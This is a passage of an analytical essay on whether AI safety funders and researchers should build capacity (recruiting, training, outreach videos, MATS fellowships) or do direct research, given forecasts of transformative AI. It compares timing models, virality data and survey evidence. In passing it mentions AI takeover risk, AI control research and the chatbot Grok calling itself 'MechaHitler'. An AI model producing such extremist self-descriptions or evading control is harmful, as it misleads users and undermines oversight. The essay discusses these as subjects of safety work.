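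He gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a prominent believer in short timelines. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, four years away. But he gave about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5. A book takes about five years from plan to real influence, so by his estimate a book project keeps 80% of the value it would have without the deadline. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now finds the argument for that less convincing. Founding a field, finishing a PhD or training students takes about as long. He guesses that if someone's best option, ignoring AI timelines, would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time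 once they took timelines into account.

Other estimates leave less time to build capacity. In April 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from around 15%.

A probability p that the deadline arrives within n years corresponds to a constant annual hazard of −ln(1 − p)/n, so all three estimates can go into the hazard rule.

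| Estimate | Yearly hazard | Growth above which building wins | Value kept by a project that pays off in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 1 in 5 within five years | 4.5% | 4.6% a year | 80% |
| Redwood Research: just under 30% by the end of 2028 | About 13% | About 14% a year | About half |
| Kokotajlo: even odds within four years | 17% | 19% a year | 42% |

The estimates refer to different events, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much the disagreement matters in practice. A five-year project needs to be 1.25 times as valuable as one that produces results immediately by Ord's estimate, and 2.4 times as valuable by Kokotajlo's. A good five-year project can meet either requirement, which supports Ord's view that slow projects shouldn't be ruled out. A field growing by 10% a year easily meets the requirement under Ord's estimate but not under the other two.

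Redwood's revision alone would have reversed some decisions. Its earlier estimate, a 15% chance by the end of 2028, corresponds to a hazard of about 6% a year. Growth of 10% a year exceeds that hazard but not the 13% implied by the revised estimate.

A constant hazard fits these forecasts poorly in the long run, however. At 17% a year, the chance of having more than 25 years left is only 1.3%, whereas in Kokotajlo's forecast it is about 10%. Building capacity is worthwhile whenever g multiplied by the average time left exceeds 1, and a 10% chance of more than 25 years adds at least 2.5 years to that average. So given his timelines, the case for building capacity is stronger than the table suggests, at least if work done decades from now would be as useful as work done soon.

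Ord's 80% may also be too high for projects whose effects come in several stages. Their value depends on when the final output arrives, which can be long after the capacity is built. If a book's main benefit is that readers change careers, and those readers need another five years before they achieve much, the project keeps only 64% of its value at Ord's hazard rate and 18% at Kokotajlo's.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

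The probability of a deadline isn't all that matters, because an organisation might achieve more in some scenarios than in others. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from the non-profit Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) call the expected impact within a given scenario "leverage". They compare worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Anyone using their results still has to multiply the leverage in each scenario by its probability.

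The usual case for concentrating on early dates is that fewer people are working on them and the danger of AI taking control is greater. MacAskill and Taylor add that later dates leave more time for resources to compound. They estimate that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by about 2 to 6 in the eight years between 2027 and 2035.

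But those resources might do less good per unit. Governments and other funders will have had time to notice the problem too, and there may be less risk left for one community to remove.

The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how well the future would go without one. To estimate this, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chances of four things and multiplied them: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and reflecting and cooperating well afterwards. For 2027, Taylor arrived at 0.21 and MacAskill at 0.044, on a scale where 1 is a near-best future. Both still thought a 2035 world would be better than a 2027 one, Taylor by 29% and MacAskill by 54%.

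It follows that a researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should aim at 2027 instead if the reduction there would be more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The note's advice differs by what a person has to offer:

| Who | Scenario to focus on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start now | 2027 | Skilled people are scarce, and there is no time to train more |
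| Funders of work against AI takeover | About 2035 | Large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry |
| People trying to improve a future without a takeover | About 2045, tentatively | Humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover |

The switching rule helps explain the first two rows. An experienced researcher can already do research, and by December 2026 the earliest scenario left little more than a year. At 25% growth a year, building more capacity can't make up for the lost research in that time. A funder, by contrast, needs organisations and staff to turn money into research, and after a longer wait the money might even buy research labour from AI systems.

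The authors warn that their ranking of the three dates could reverse if they used a slightly different model or repeated the exercise on another day. The advice to researchers and funders is more reliable than the percentages because it depends mainly on how quickly each resource can turn into useful work.

Historical growth figures also need care, because g in the switching rule is the growth that people would achieve if they all worked on growth. A community that grew 10% a year while devoting a fifth of its time to recruitment might have grown much faster by devoting all of it, or barely faster if most newcomers joined without being recruited. The historical rate could therefore be too low or too high, and telling which requires evidence of how much growth came from recruitment.

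Work aimed at an early date can still be useful if AI arrives later. MacAskill and Taylor note that direct work on short timelines also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI takes longer than expected. Work aimed at a later date helps less if AI arrives early. For example, outreach to school pupils does little by 2027, however useful it would have been by 2045.

### A movement with both people and money

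A model with only one kind of capacity can't represent a movement in which money earns interest while people join, leave and recruit. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021), a project mentored by the economist Philip Trammell, treats capital and labour as separate stocks. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money to donate. The movement can spend its capital on direct work or recruitment, or leave it invested.

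The main result applies to a "patient" movement, which is one where

δ < r − γη

Here r is the return on capital and γ is the growth of labour productivity. The discount rate δ covers any preference for earlier benefits plus the yearly risk of losing everything through theft, changed values or catastrophe. η measures how quickly returns diminish, where 0 means proportional returns and 1 means logarithmic ones.

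For such a movement, Sempere found that membership eventually levels off even if everyone plans perfectly. A fixed percentage of members leaves each year, so losses grow with the movement's size, while recruitment has steeply diminishing returns. If 5% leave each year and the movement can't recruit more than 500 people a year, it can't stay above 10,000 members. Ord described this plateau, and Sempere derived it from assumptions about joining and leaving.

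Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work both keep growing, but almost always at different rates, so one of them eventually takes nearly all the money. If recruitment does, because members are so much scarcer than money, the movement is in what Sempere calls a "Ponzi-esque" state.

*Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2021), an earlier draft, suggests a more practical rule. If money spent on recruitment returns 10% a year and invested capital returns 6%, the movement should spend on recruitment until its return has fallen to just above 6%. Sempere offers this as a hypothesis rather than a theorem. Like the hazard rule, this rule compares growth with an outside rate. The amount needed to bring the return down doesn't depend on how rich the movement is, so a poor movement may have to spend nearly all its capital on recruitment and still not reach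 that point.

AI safety probably doesn't qualify as patient in Sempere's sense. The 2020 draft's example assumes returns of 6%, growth of 3% in what members can contribute, and η of 1.1. With those values, a movement is patient only if δ is below 2.7% a year. The draft uses 0.5%, but if useful work ends when transformative AI arrives, even Ord's estimate implies at least 4.5%, and the model's long-run results no longer apply. Sempere also leaves out research that makes later work more efficient, and doesn't consider that work could lower δ by reducing the risk, which is the purpose of AI safety work.

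The idea that people and money can become scarce at different times carries over. The project changed Trammell's mind on this. In 2020 he had argued that the balance between the two simply fluctuates, so members should keep earning to give (taking well-paid jobs in order to donate). The model suggested that a movement should phase this out as its capital accumulates.

### Spending a fund before an unknown date

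In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model specifically for AI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. In the model, a single funder owns all the money set aside for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on gaining influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

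In the model, research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and influence includes personal connections and policy. Spending adds to both stocks, which lose value over time. Influence loses value much faster than research, with a half-life of 2.8 years. Together the two stocks determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The best spending plan has the highest chance of success averaged over all the dates at which AGI might arrive.

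Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year during the 2020s. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. The best rate was about 12% with even odds of AGI by 2040 and a problem of medium difficulty, and about 35% with even odds by 2030 and a hard problem.

In the model, a harder problem called for faster spending if AGI was likely by 2030, but slower spending if it was likely by 2040. The S-shaped curve is a plausible reason. A funder on the flat early part can save for a later push, but saving helps only if there is time for one. The curve may also explain why the funder spent a larger share of its money each year when it started with ten times as much, since it could go straight to the steep part.

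In the kiln model, the funder should save almost everything until near the end. Cook and Corlouer's funder doesn't, because spending has diminishing returns within each year. In their equations, the research gained in a year rises with spending to the power 0.3, so twice the money buys only 1.23 times the research. Spreading a budget evenly over ten years therefore produces five times as much research as spending it all in one. Investing the budget at 20% for nine years and then spending it all in one year would increase that year's research only 1.6 times, far too little to make up the difference.

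Their alternate model has one stock of capacity, made up of things that grow, such as people, skills and trust. The community can "crunch" by using up capacity to produce things that help immediately but soon lose their value. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the community should start by using no more than about 3% of its capacity a year. If it is 2030, the community should start with between 5% and 10%. In every case, the heaviest crunching begins only after the most likely year for AGI has passed, because waiting has the higher expected value while capacity grows faster than the likelihood of AGI falls.

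Both models are now out of date. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as committed to effective altruism was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within three weeks of publication. The inputs were also rough. The main model has around 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook admitted spending "at least five minutes" on each, "sometimes no more". When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, which was at the bottom of the original range but still above what funders were spending.

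Cook and Corlouer thought their biggest omission was research by people outside the funder's control. Leaving it out is harmless if outsiders do very little, but if they do a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

Trammell raised a related objection. He accepted the calculation in principle if one actor controls the whole budget and nobody else reacts, but said that a funder with only part of the budget is in a strategic game, where spending more may lead others to spend less. His own simpler model of such a game had led him to different conclusions. Cook replied that funders working on AI risk share a goal, so treating them as a single actor is a reasonable approximation. He added that he doubted their work changed the behaviour of AI companies very much.

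Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One concerned a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is imminent, after which the funder can spend whatever it has left. The model used different exponents for research spending before and after the alarm, 0.3 and 0.05, to represent worse returns in a panic. But with different exponents, the unit of money can change which period appears to have better returns. Measured in millions, $100 million is 100 units and buys 4.0 units of research before the alarm and 1.3 after it. Measured in billions, the same sum is 0.1 units and buys 0.5 before and 0.9 after.

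Cook accepted the point and proposed fixing it by keeping one exponent and multiplying the returns after the alarm by a constant. He also noted that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm, so this error didn't affect them, but he hadn't yet worked through the other errors. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The argument for spending steadily is stronger, since it assumes only that a field can't use ten years' money well in one year.

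## A public video by Palisade Research

On 19 February 2026, Palisade Research launched a YouTube channel with a long video about the history of AI and how little anyone understands the inner workings of modern AI systems. Petr Lebedev, who made the video, led Palisade's science communication and had written and directed for Veritasium, a popular science channel. He mainly wanted viewers to understand that developers "grow" these systems by training them rather than programming them line by line. The video had 850,000 views when the brick essay was written.

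Palisade Research says its mission is to help people and institutions understand AI well enough to avoid permanently losing power to AI agents. Jeffrey Ladish, its director, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was now plenty of research, so the field needed people to explain its findings to the rest of the world. In terms of the brick analogy, he thinks research is no longer the bottleneck.

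Palisade wants to change how people think about AI, not only warn them. In test briefings, its staff asked participants how they would solve a simple cipher, then let them watch an AI model try one idea after another until it succeeded. Participants who had insisted that AI can't be creative stopped raising that objection. An earlier version with a graduate-level maths problem had less effect because nobody could follow what the model was doing.

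The essay's author prefers to judge the video by whether it contributes to a process that will keep reaching more people until there are enough to matter, rather than by how many people it reached. The author's example is 70 million US citizens who know that AI systems are grown and that people can't always control them, which would noticeably affect politics as long as others design and promote the policies.

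The author estimates that the video slightly changed the worldviews of 100,000 people, or about one person for every eight or nine views. This estimate comes from the brick analogy rather than a survey of viewers, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller.

### How much sharing would it take?

If the reproduction number R is below 1, an initial 850,000 viewers lead to a total audience of 850,000 / (1 − R).

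| R | Total audience | Share of the audience brought in by other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 million | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8.5 million | 90% |
| 0.98 | 42.5 million | 98% |
| 0.988 | About 70 million | 98.8% |

When R is close to 1, small differences in it have a large effect. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the audience, and no survey could measure R that precisely. But the last column gives a rough test, because R equals the share of viewers who came through another viewer. If the video were on course for 70 million, only about one viewer in 82 would have found it any other way.

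The table also overstates the video's reach, because the 850,000 views already include people whose friends sent them the link. If R was 0.5 and the sharing had finished, the original audience was 425,000 and sharing will not add another 850,000 views.

The speed of sharing also matters. If each round takes a month, an R of 0.988 produces an audience of only about 25 million after three years. Reaching 70 million in that time would require an R of about 1.04.

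Figures from two similar videos suggest that direct sharing is far below this level. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, made both videos, one about the *AI 2027* scenario and the other about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Links from outside YouTube brought in about 4% of the traffic to the first and 1.1% to the second, which would correspond to R values of 0.04 and 0.01.

Those percentages leave out people who heard about a video and searched for it. They also leave out YouTube's recommendations, which arguably belong in R if the site shows a video to more people because earlier viewers watched it. For a video like this, recommendations probably matter far more than links from friends. Lebedev now runs his own channel, SciencePetr. In a funding application on Manifund, he said the most likely way for it to fail was getting stuck outside YouTube's suggested feed.

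### How content spreads online

A post can reach a large audience because one popular account shows it to everyone, or because people pass it along in a long chain. According to *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), a survey of the field, Goel and colleagues used data on billions of sharing events on Twitter and proposed a measure to tell these apart. The measure, structural virality, is the average number of steps between two people in the tree of shares. If 99 people all get a post from the same source, the structural virality is 1.98. If those 99 people and the source form a single chain instead, it is 33.7.

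Most real cascades are short. In *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023), a study of tweets about the Irish abortion referendum, cascades went a median of one step from their source and a mean of 1.89. The median structural virality was 1.33, which is the value for a cascade of three people, so about half of the cascades had no more than three people.

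A large audience isn't good evidence of a long chain either. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports a fairly low correlation between a cascade's size and its structural virality, and shows two cascades of about 200 users each with completely different shapes. *On the Virality of Animated GIFs on Tumblr* (2021) found that animated images spread about 208% wider than other visual posts but only 24% deeper. Their advantage came mostly from more people sharing at the same distance from the source.

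R also depends on the audience. *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024) models people who pass on only content that is close enough to their own opinion. In one set of simulations, people shared almost nothing until their tolerance for different views reached about 0.1, after which sharing grew. A video about AI risk could therefore spread well among people who already worry about AI and stop when it reaches everyone else. An R measured in the video's first week would then be too high for the rest of the country.

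These studies mostly cover posts that people can share with one click, so they are only indirect evidence about a long YouTube video. They still suggest that ordinary sharing is very unlikely to produce an R of 0.988. The video could have reached its 850,000 views even if hardly any viewers passed it on.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

If the video is judged by the audience it reached, the natural comparison is with what else the money could have bought. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made the first public attempt at this for AI safety channels. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

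views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, where 1 is a random person anywhere in the world. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear. Abramovitch and Chen divided the result by cost, including the market value of unpaid time and subtracting advertising revenue.

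Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar buys about 8 unadjusted minutes of advertising on YouTube or during the Super Bowl, or 10 minutes of a person's time at the average global income. The best results came from channels that earned money from their content and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

The gap between these channels and advertising is probably real, but the ranking of individual channels is much less certain. Michaël Trazzi, who posts AI safety clips on TikTok, said the comparison had understated his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs by a factor of three. He calculated 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch accepted that the data could contain mistakes but defended the cost figure, saying it included work Trazzi had done before his grant. Miles calculated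 that his figure was too low by a factor of more than 12, partly because it left out his popular videos on another channel, Computerphile.

The ranking also depends on the unit. When the researcher Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times as many as the runner-up. Abramovitch prefers minutes because he doubts that anyone has ever acted on a video of a minute or less. Dickens thinks the hundredth minute does much less for a viewer than the first. Neither had evidence of what viewers did afterwards.

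### The objection from Doom Debates

Doom Debates, a show on which Liron Shapira challenges guests about the risk of human extinction from AI, ranked third from the bottom. Shapira objected that the method would have given the chip company Nvidia or the podcaster Lex Fridman a low score in their first year. A new project pays most of its costs before it has built an audience, so comparing it with a ten-year-old channel favours the older one regardless of their prospects.

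Abramovitch and Chen had expected this, because many creators wanted credit for future growth. Abramovitch replied that every creator could argue that their channel would grow, so counting future growth would introduce a lot of bias. He thought the fairest approach was to measure past results, make small grants and expand the projects that worked. However, the original post tells funders to consider growth rates, and Chen agreed with Shapira that growth is a key reason to start such a show.

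Shapira is right about the measure. Suppose two channels cost the same and each get 1.2 million views in their first year, one at a steady 100,000 a month and the other growing by 20% a month. They have the same score, but the growing channel gets about 225,000 views in the twelfth month. If both trends continue, it will get 10.7 million views in its second year, compared with 1.2 million for the steady channel.

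Abramovitch is right that a creator's hopes shouldn't count as data. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) recounts telling a group of creators that his show was about 1% of where it needed to be, which might mean it was halfway there because such things grow exponentially. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, and the show may well have doubled that many times since it started in mid-2024. But early doublings are easier, since going from a hundred viewers to two hundred takes a few recommendations.

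His figures since then don't settle the matter. In February 2026, the show had about 2,000 watch-hours per video and released one or two videos a week, or roughly 9,000 to 17,000 hours a month. Later in the year, Shapira reported over 20,000 hours a month in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* and hoped for 10 to 100 times as much within one to three years. Growth since February could be 15% if the show was then releasing two videos a week, or 130% if it was releasing one. Even tenfold growth in three years requires watch-hours to more than double every year, so 15% would be far too slow and 130% would be more than enough.

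The show looks reasonable even without growth. It spends $150,000 a year on production, so 20,000 viewer-hours a month is about 96 viewer-minutes per dollar. This figure excludes podcast listeners and Shapira's unpaid time. If his time is worth another $150,000 a year, the figure falls to 48, which is still several times what a dollar of advertising buys.

### Telling a growing channel from a flat one

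A channel's total views rise whether or not the channel is growing, so a better measure is how many views each new video gets in its first month, excluding views from paid advertising and existing subscribers. Dickens suggested fitting an exponential curve to a channel's views and giving less weight to channels with only a few videos.

His caution about small numbers is justified. 80,000 Hours expected its *AI 2027* video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By late December 2025 it had 8.9 million, so even the top of that range was too low by a factor of 178. The follow-up had 2.7 million, and a curve fitted to just these two videos would predict a collapse in the channel's views.

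Suppose a channel releases one video a month and its videos typically land a factor of three above or below the trend. After twelve videos, growth of 20% a month would barely stand out from the noise. Growth of 5% a month (80% a year) would take about 29 videos, or nearly two and a half years, to detect. A funder with a short deadline will often have to decide before they can tell from the data whether the channel is growing.

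Even a clear upward trend could have other causes. Shapira expects public interest in AI risk to rise rapidly, which would help every channel on the subject grow. He also describes a "snowball" in which a larger audience attracts better-known guests, who attract a larger audience. To tell these effects apart, a funder would need to know whether the show is growing faster than similar ones and whether people who come for a famous guest return for the next episode.

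A second burst of views also doesn't prove compounding. In the model in *Do Cascades Recur?* (2016), content that spreads moderately well keeps coming back because separate bursts occur in different parts of a network. The most contagious content tends to have one large peak, since the first burst reaches nearly everyone and leaves few people for the next.

A comparison of established channels also leaves out those that failed. Jamie Harris pointed out in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post that anyone judging whether to fund new YouTubers has to include the ones who never found an audience.

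### Creators, journalists and recruits

The essay's author suggests another way for the video to compound. A creator with a large audience might see it and make a similar video, which inspires others, until *The New York Times* treats AI that improves itself as a real event rather than an interesting theory. In this case, videos multiply rather than viewers. If just one of the 850,000 viewers makes an equally popular video that would not otherwise exist, R is 1 for that step, even if nobody else mentions the original. For growth to continue, that video has to lead to another.

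Influential people can help content spread. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) examined posts with more than 5,000 reposts and traced the chain that followed the first person to share each one, comparing more and less influential sharers. But a sample of only successful posts can't show how often an influencer shares a post that then fails to spread. When Hank Green, a very popular science YouTuber, urged his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, 80,000 Hours saw no clear rise in views, though it thought he had probably brought in subscribers.

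Organisations have also started to train creators directly, which the essay's author calls a possible "media-fellowship". In February 2026, Shapira spoke to the Frame Fellowship, which brings video-makers to San Francisco and gives them mentors and production support. Mox planned a three-month programme for twenty people. The author treats such a fellowship like the school for brickmakers, and considers 1,000 times as much content plenty and ten times as much too little. Going from 850,000 views to 70 million is an 82-fold increase, which lies between the two. Twenty creators could reach 70 million views without any compounding if each made about four videos as popular as Palisade's, although many of the views would come from the same people.

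Press and film appearances reach people who would never look for Palisade's channel. Ladish appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that the trailer had 5.8 million views, nearly seven times as many as Palisade's video. It is hard to credit the YouTube video with any of this because, as Palisade Research notes, *The Wall Street Journal* and the BBC had already covered its experiments in 2025.

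The video may have done more for Lebedev, who made it. His channel, SciencePetr, has about 40,000 subscribers and has received $35,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and $120,000 from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. He cites the Palisade video in his application for more money. But he had already made dozens of videos for Veritasium, so he could probably have found funding without it.

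Viewers' actions depend heavily on what a video asks them to do. A video by a small channel, Siliconversations, was almost entirely about emailing politicians, and its roughly 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one per 40 views. Trazzi reports that a collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much larger channel, produced far fewer emails from many more views. If Palisade's video had matched the smaller channel's rate, it would have produced about 21,000 emails. That would be a substantial direct result, but it would compound only if those emails led to something that brought in more people.

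Recruits are even harder to see in the statistics. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first, although other channels had more views. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. The sample was small and came mostly from places where people interested in AI safety already meet, and those three might have joined the field anyway. But three careers could easily be worth more than several hundred thousand views from people who then carried on as before.

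## Training researchers or doing research: MATS and Redwood

A new AI safety researcher may contribute for decades, so an organisation that trains researchers could be responsible for more research than one that does the research itself. MATS and Redwood Research both started in 2021, MATS to train researchers and Redwood to do research.

MATS draws its mentors from AI companies, government institutes and non-profits, including Redwood. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes a 12-week program that gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. Redwood mainly studies AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems while preventing them from doing harm, even if they try to. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of the people working in the field, puts MATS's staff at about 20 and Redwood's at about 10.

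Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, compared it with MATS in an interview for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He described them as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and thought it "very unclear" which was better. MATS looked "at the very least competitive" to him because it had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad to have. He added that any rule of thumb that would have led people not to work at MATS in its early days now looks badly wrong.

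This is Shlegeris's impression, not a measurement. It carries some weight because he chose research himself. But he was talking to a funder of MATS, and Redwood has hired at least one researcher who first came to Redwood through MATS.

The essay's author goes further and argues that many of the people larger safety organisations are now hiring could found or help lead capacity-building organisations, and would achieve more by doing so. Shlegeris didn't know how many of them had the ability, but he said those who do should strongly consider it.

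### The multiplier argument

The essay starts by comparing two ways a person could spend a little time: doing research, or getting an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, the person's lifetime impact almost doubles.

The author names two premises, one about how good the person's own research would have been and the other about how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. The essay is mostly about the second. On the first, the author offers intuitions and admits to having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

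The argument also depends on how much time is left. Suppose recruiting the friend takes a full year, and the friend then needs a year of training. The table shows the years of research by both people before the deadline.

| Years until the deadline | Research if nobody recruits | Research if recruiting succeeds | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 years | 57 years | 4% |
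| 10 | 10 years | 17 years | 13% |
| 5 | 5 years | 7 years | 33% |
| 3 | 3 years | 3 years | 100% |

A year is a long time to spend on one friend. If a month is enough, a 4% chance of success justifies the effort even with three years left. The essay's author, replying to a question about short timelines, said that many recruits, including some university students, start doing useful work in less than a year. The author therefore thinks short timelines weaken the case for work with school pupils, but not for most other capacity building.

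A researcher who recruits one equal colleague multiplies their impact only once, unless that colleague also recruits someone. If every recruit brings in exactly one more person, the field grows steadily by one person per round. Growth compounds only if recruits bring in, on average, more than one other person each by mentoring, persuading or employing them.

Some people recruited into AI safety go on to train or organise others. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023, founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and later returned to MATS as a mentor. Gabriel Wu joined a small group of Harvard students who discussed existential risk over dinner, went on to lead the university's AI safety group, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and has helped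 to run it since 2022.

The author acknowledges choosing these people because their careers went well, so their stories illustrate how a chain of recruitment can work but not how often one recruit leads to another.

### What 329 people named as influences

Coefficient Giving's broader evidence comes from a survey that the author's team ran in 2023. The team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In one question, they were asked to name the four most important influences, with no suggested answers.

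Sixty per cent of them, or about 197 people, named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
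| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The low figure for MATS means little, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. Redwood is a research organisation, but seven of the nine people who named it were thinking of its training bootcamps.

The author acknowledges several biases. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, whose staff and contacts are likely to value such work. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them think of funded programmes. Coefficient Giving was also evaluating its own grants, in an area to which it gave more than $150 million in 2025. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

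People who name something as an influence might have entered the field without it. This is a bigger problem than sampling, and even a perfectly representative sample wouldn't fix it. The survey covered people who had entered the field or were close to it, but not students who attended the same groups and chose other careers. If 60% of everyone who ever took an interest in AI risk had been through a funded programme, about 60% of the people in the field would have been through one too, even if the programmes had changed nobody's mind.

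Most careers also have several causes. Wu received a copy of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, joined the dinner group, attended a long workshop and then took a Redwood bootcamp. If each of those steps was necessary, four organisations could each claim full credit for Wu becoming a researcher. If any of them could have replaced the others, none had a counterfactual impact, as with Newton and Leibniz.

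Even a real effect may be small. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. Both could truthfully name a student group among their influences. If a programme led each of the 197 respondents to start six months earlier, the field gained about 100 years of work, compared with nearly 4,000 if each would otherwise have spent a 20-year career elsewhere.

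### What MATS achieves with $40,800

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* counts 527 alumni, who have produced more than 200 publications and founded more than 30 initiatives. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work in AI safety or security. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. According to Kidd, each additional fellow in the 2026 programmes costs $40,800.

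The 80% is less impressive than it would be for an ordinary course because MATS is so selective. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. The people it accepts are more likely than other applicants to find a job in the field without the program.

Kidd doesn't dispute this. In a forum comment, he explained that MATS aims more to speed people up than to convert them, because researchers take a long time to train and learn much of their trade by working with a few experienced mentors. Without MATS, he suggested, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

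In *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), 78% of alumni who responded thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't exist without the programme. Since "possibly" may mean a one-in-ten chance to one person and even odds to another, the share of publications that depended on MATS could be far below 78%. Ten percent of respondents said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

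MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and asked how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase what the field can do. A stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job over another, although it also saves employers time if MATS is good at spotting talent. According to the survey analysis, the results are an upper bound because enthusiastic and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

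The cost of adding a researcher to the field depends mainly on how many fellows would have joined it anyway. If 80% of fellows stay in the field, the cost is as follows.

| Share of those who stay who would not otherwise have entered the field | Cost of each additional researcher |
|---|---|
| 50% | $102,000 |
| 25% | $204,000 |
| 10% | $510,000 |

If all of them would have entered the field anyway, but MATS gets each of them there six months sooner, each additional year of research costs $102,000 in training.

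Somebody also has to pay the new researcher. If employing a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $1 million can pay an existing researcher for five years, or train a new one (at the 25% rate) and pay them for four. Training therefore doesn't get more research out of a fixed budget, but it helps when an organisation has money and can't find good people to hire. That is more likely if funding for the field grows as much as many people expect.

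Organisations may not be short of junior researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from would-be mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. He concluded that the field was short of founders and training programmes. On the page for its new *Founding and Field-Building* track, MATS also describes a shortage of managers, with more promising ideas than people to lead them.

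If Kidd is right, another researcher may take a job that someone equally good would have filled. A founder can create jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist, so the 10% of alumni who founded something may account for more of MATS's impact than the rest of the 80%.

### How large the field is and how fast it grows

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations and estimates the number of full-time staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. It counts about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in total. In 2022, the same author estimated 400.

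Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is 40% a year, but part of that is because the new list includes organisations that the earlier one missed, some of which had existed for years. Curves fitted to the new data give 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest.

The analysis behind those rates assigns each organisation its current staff for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the field look larger in its early years than it was, and its growth slower. A reader who was involved in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the analysis.

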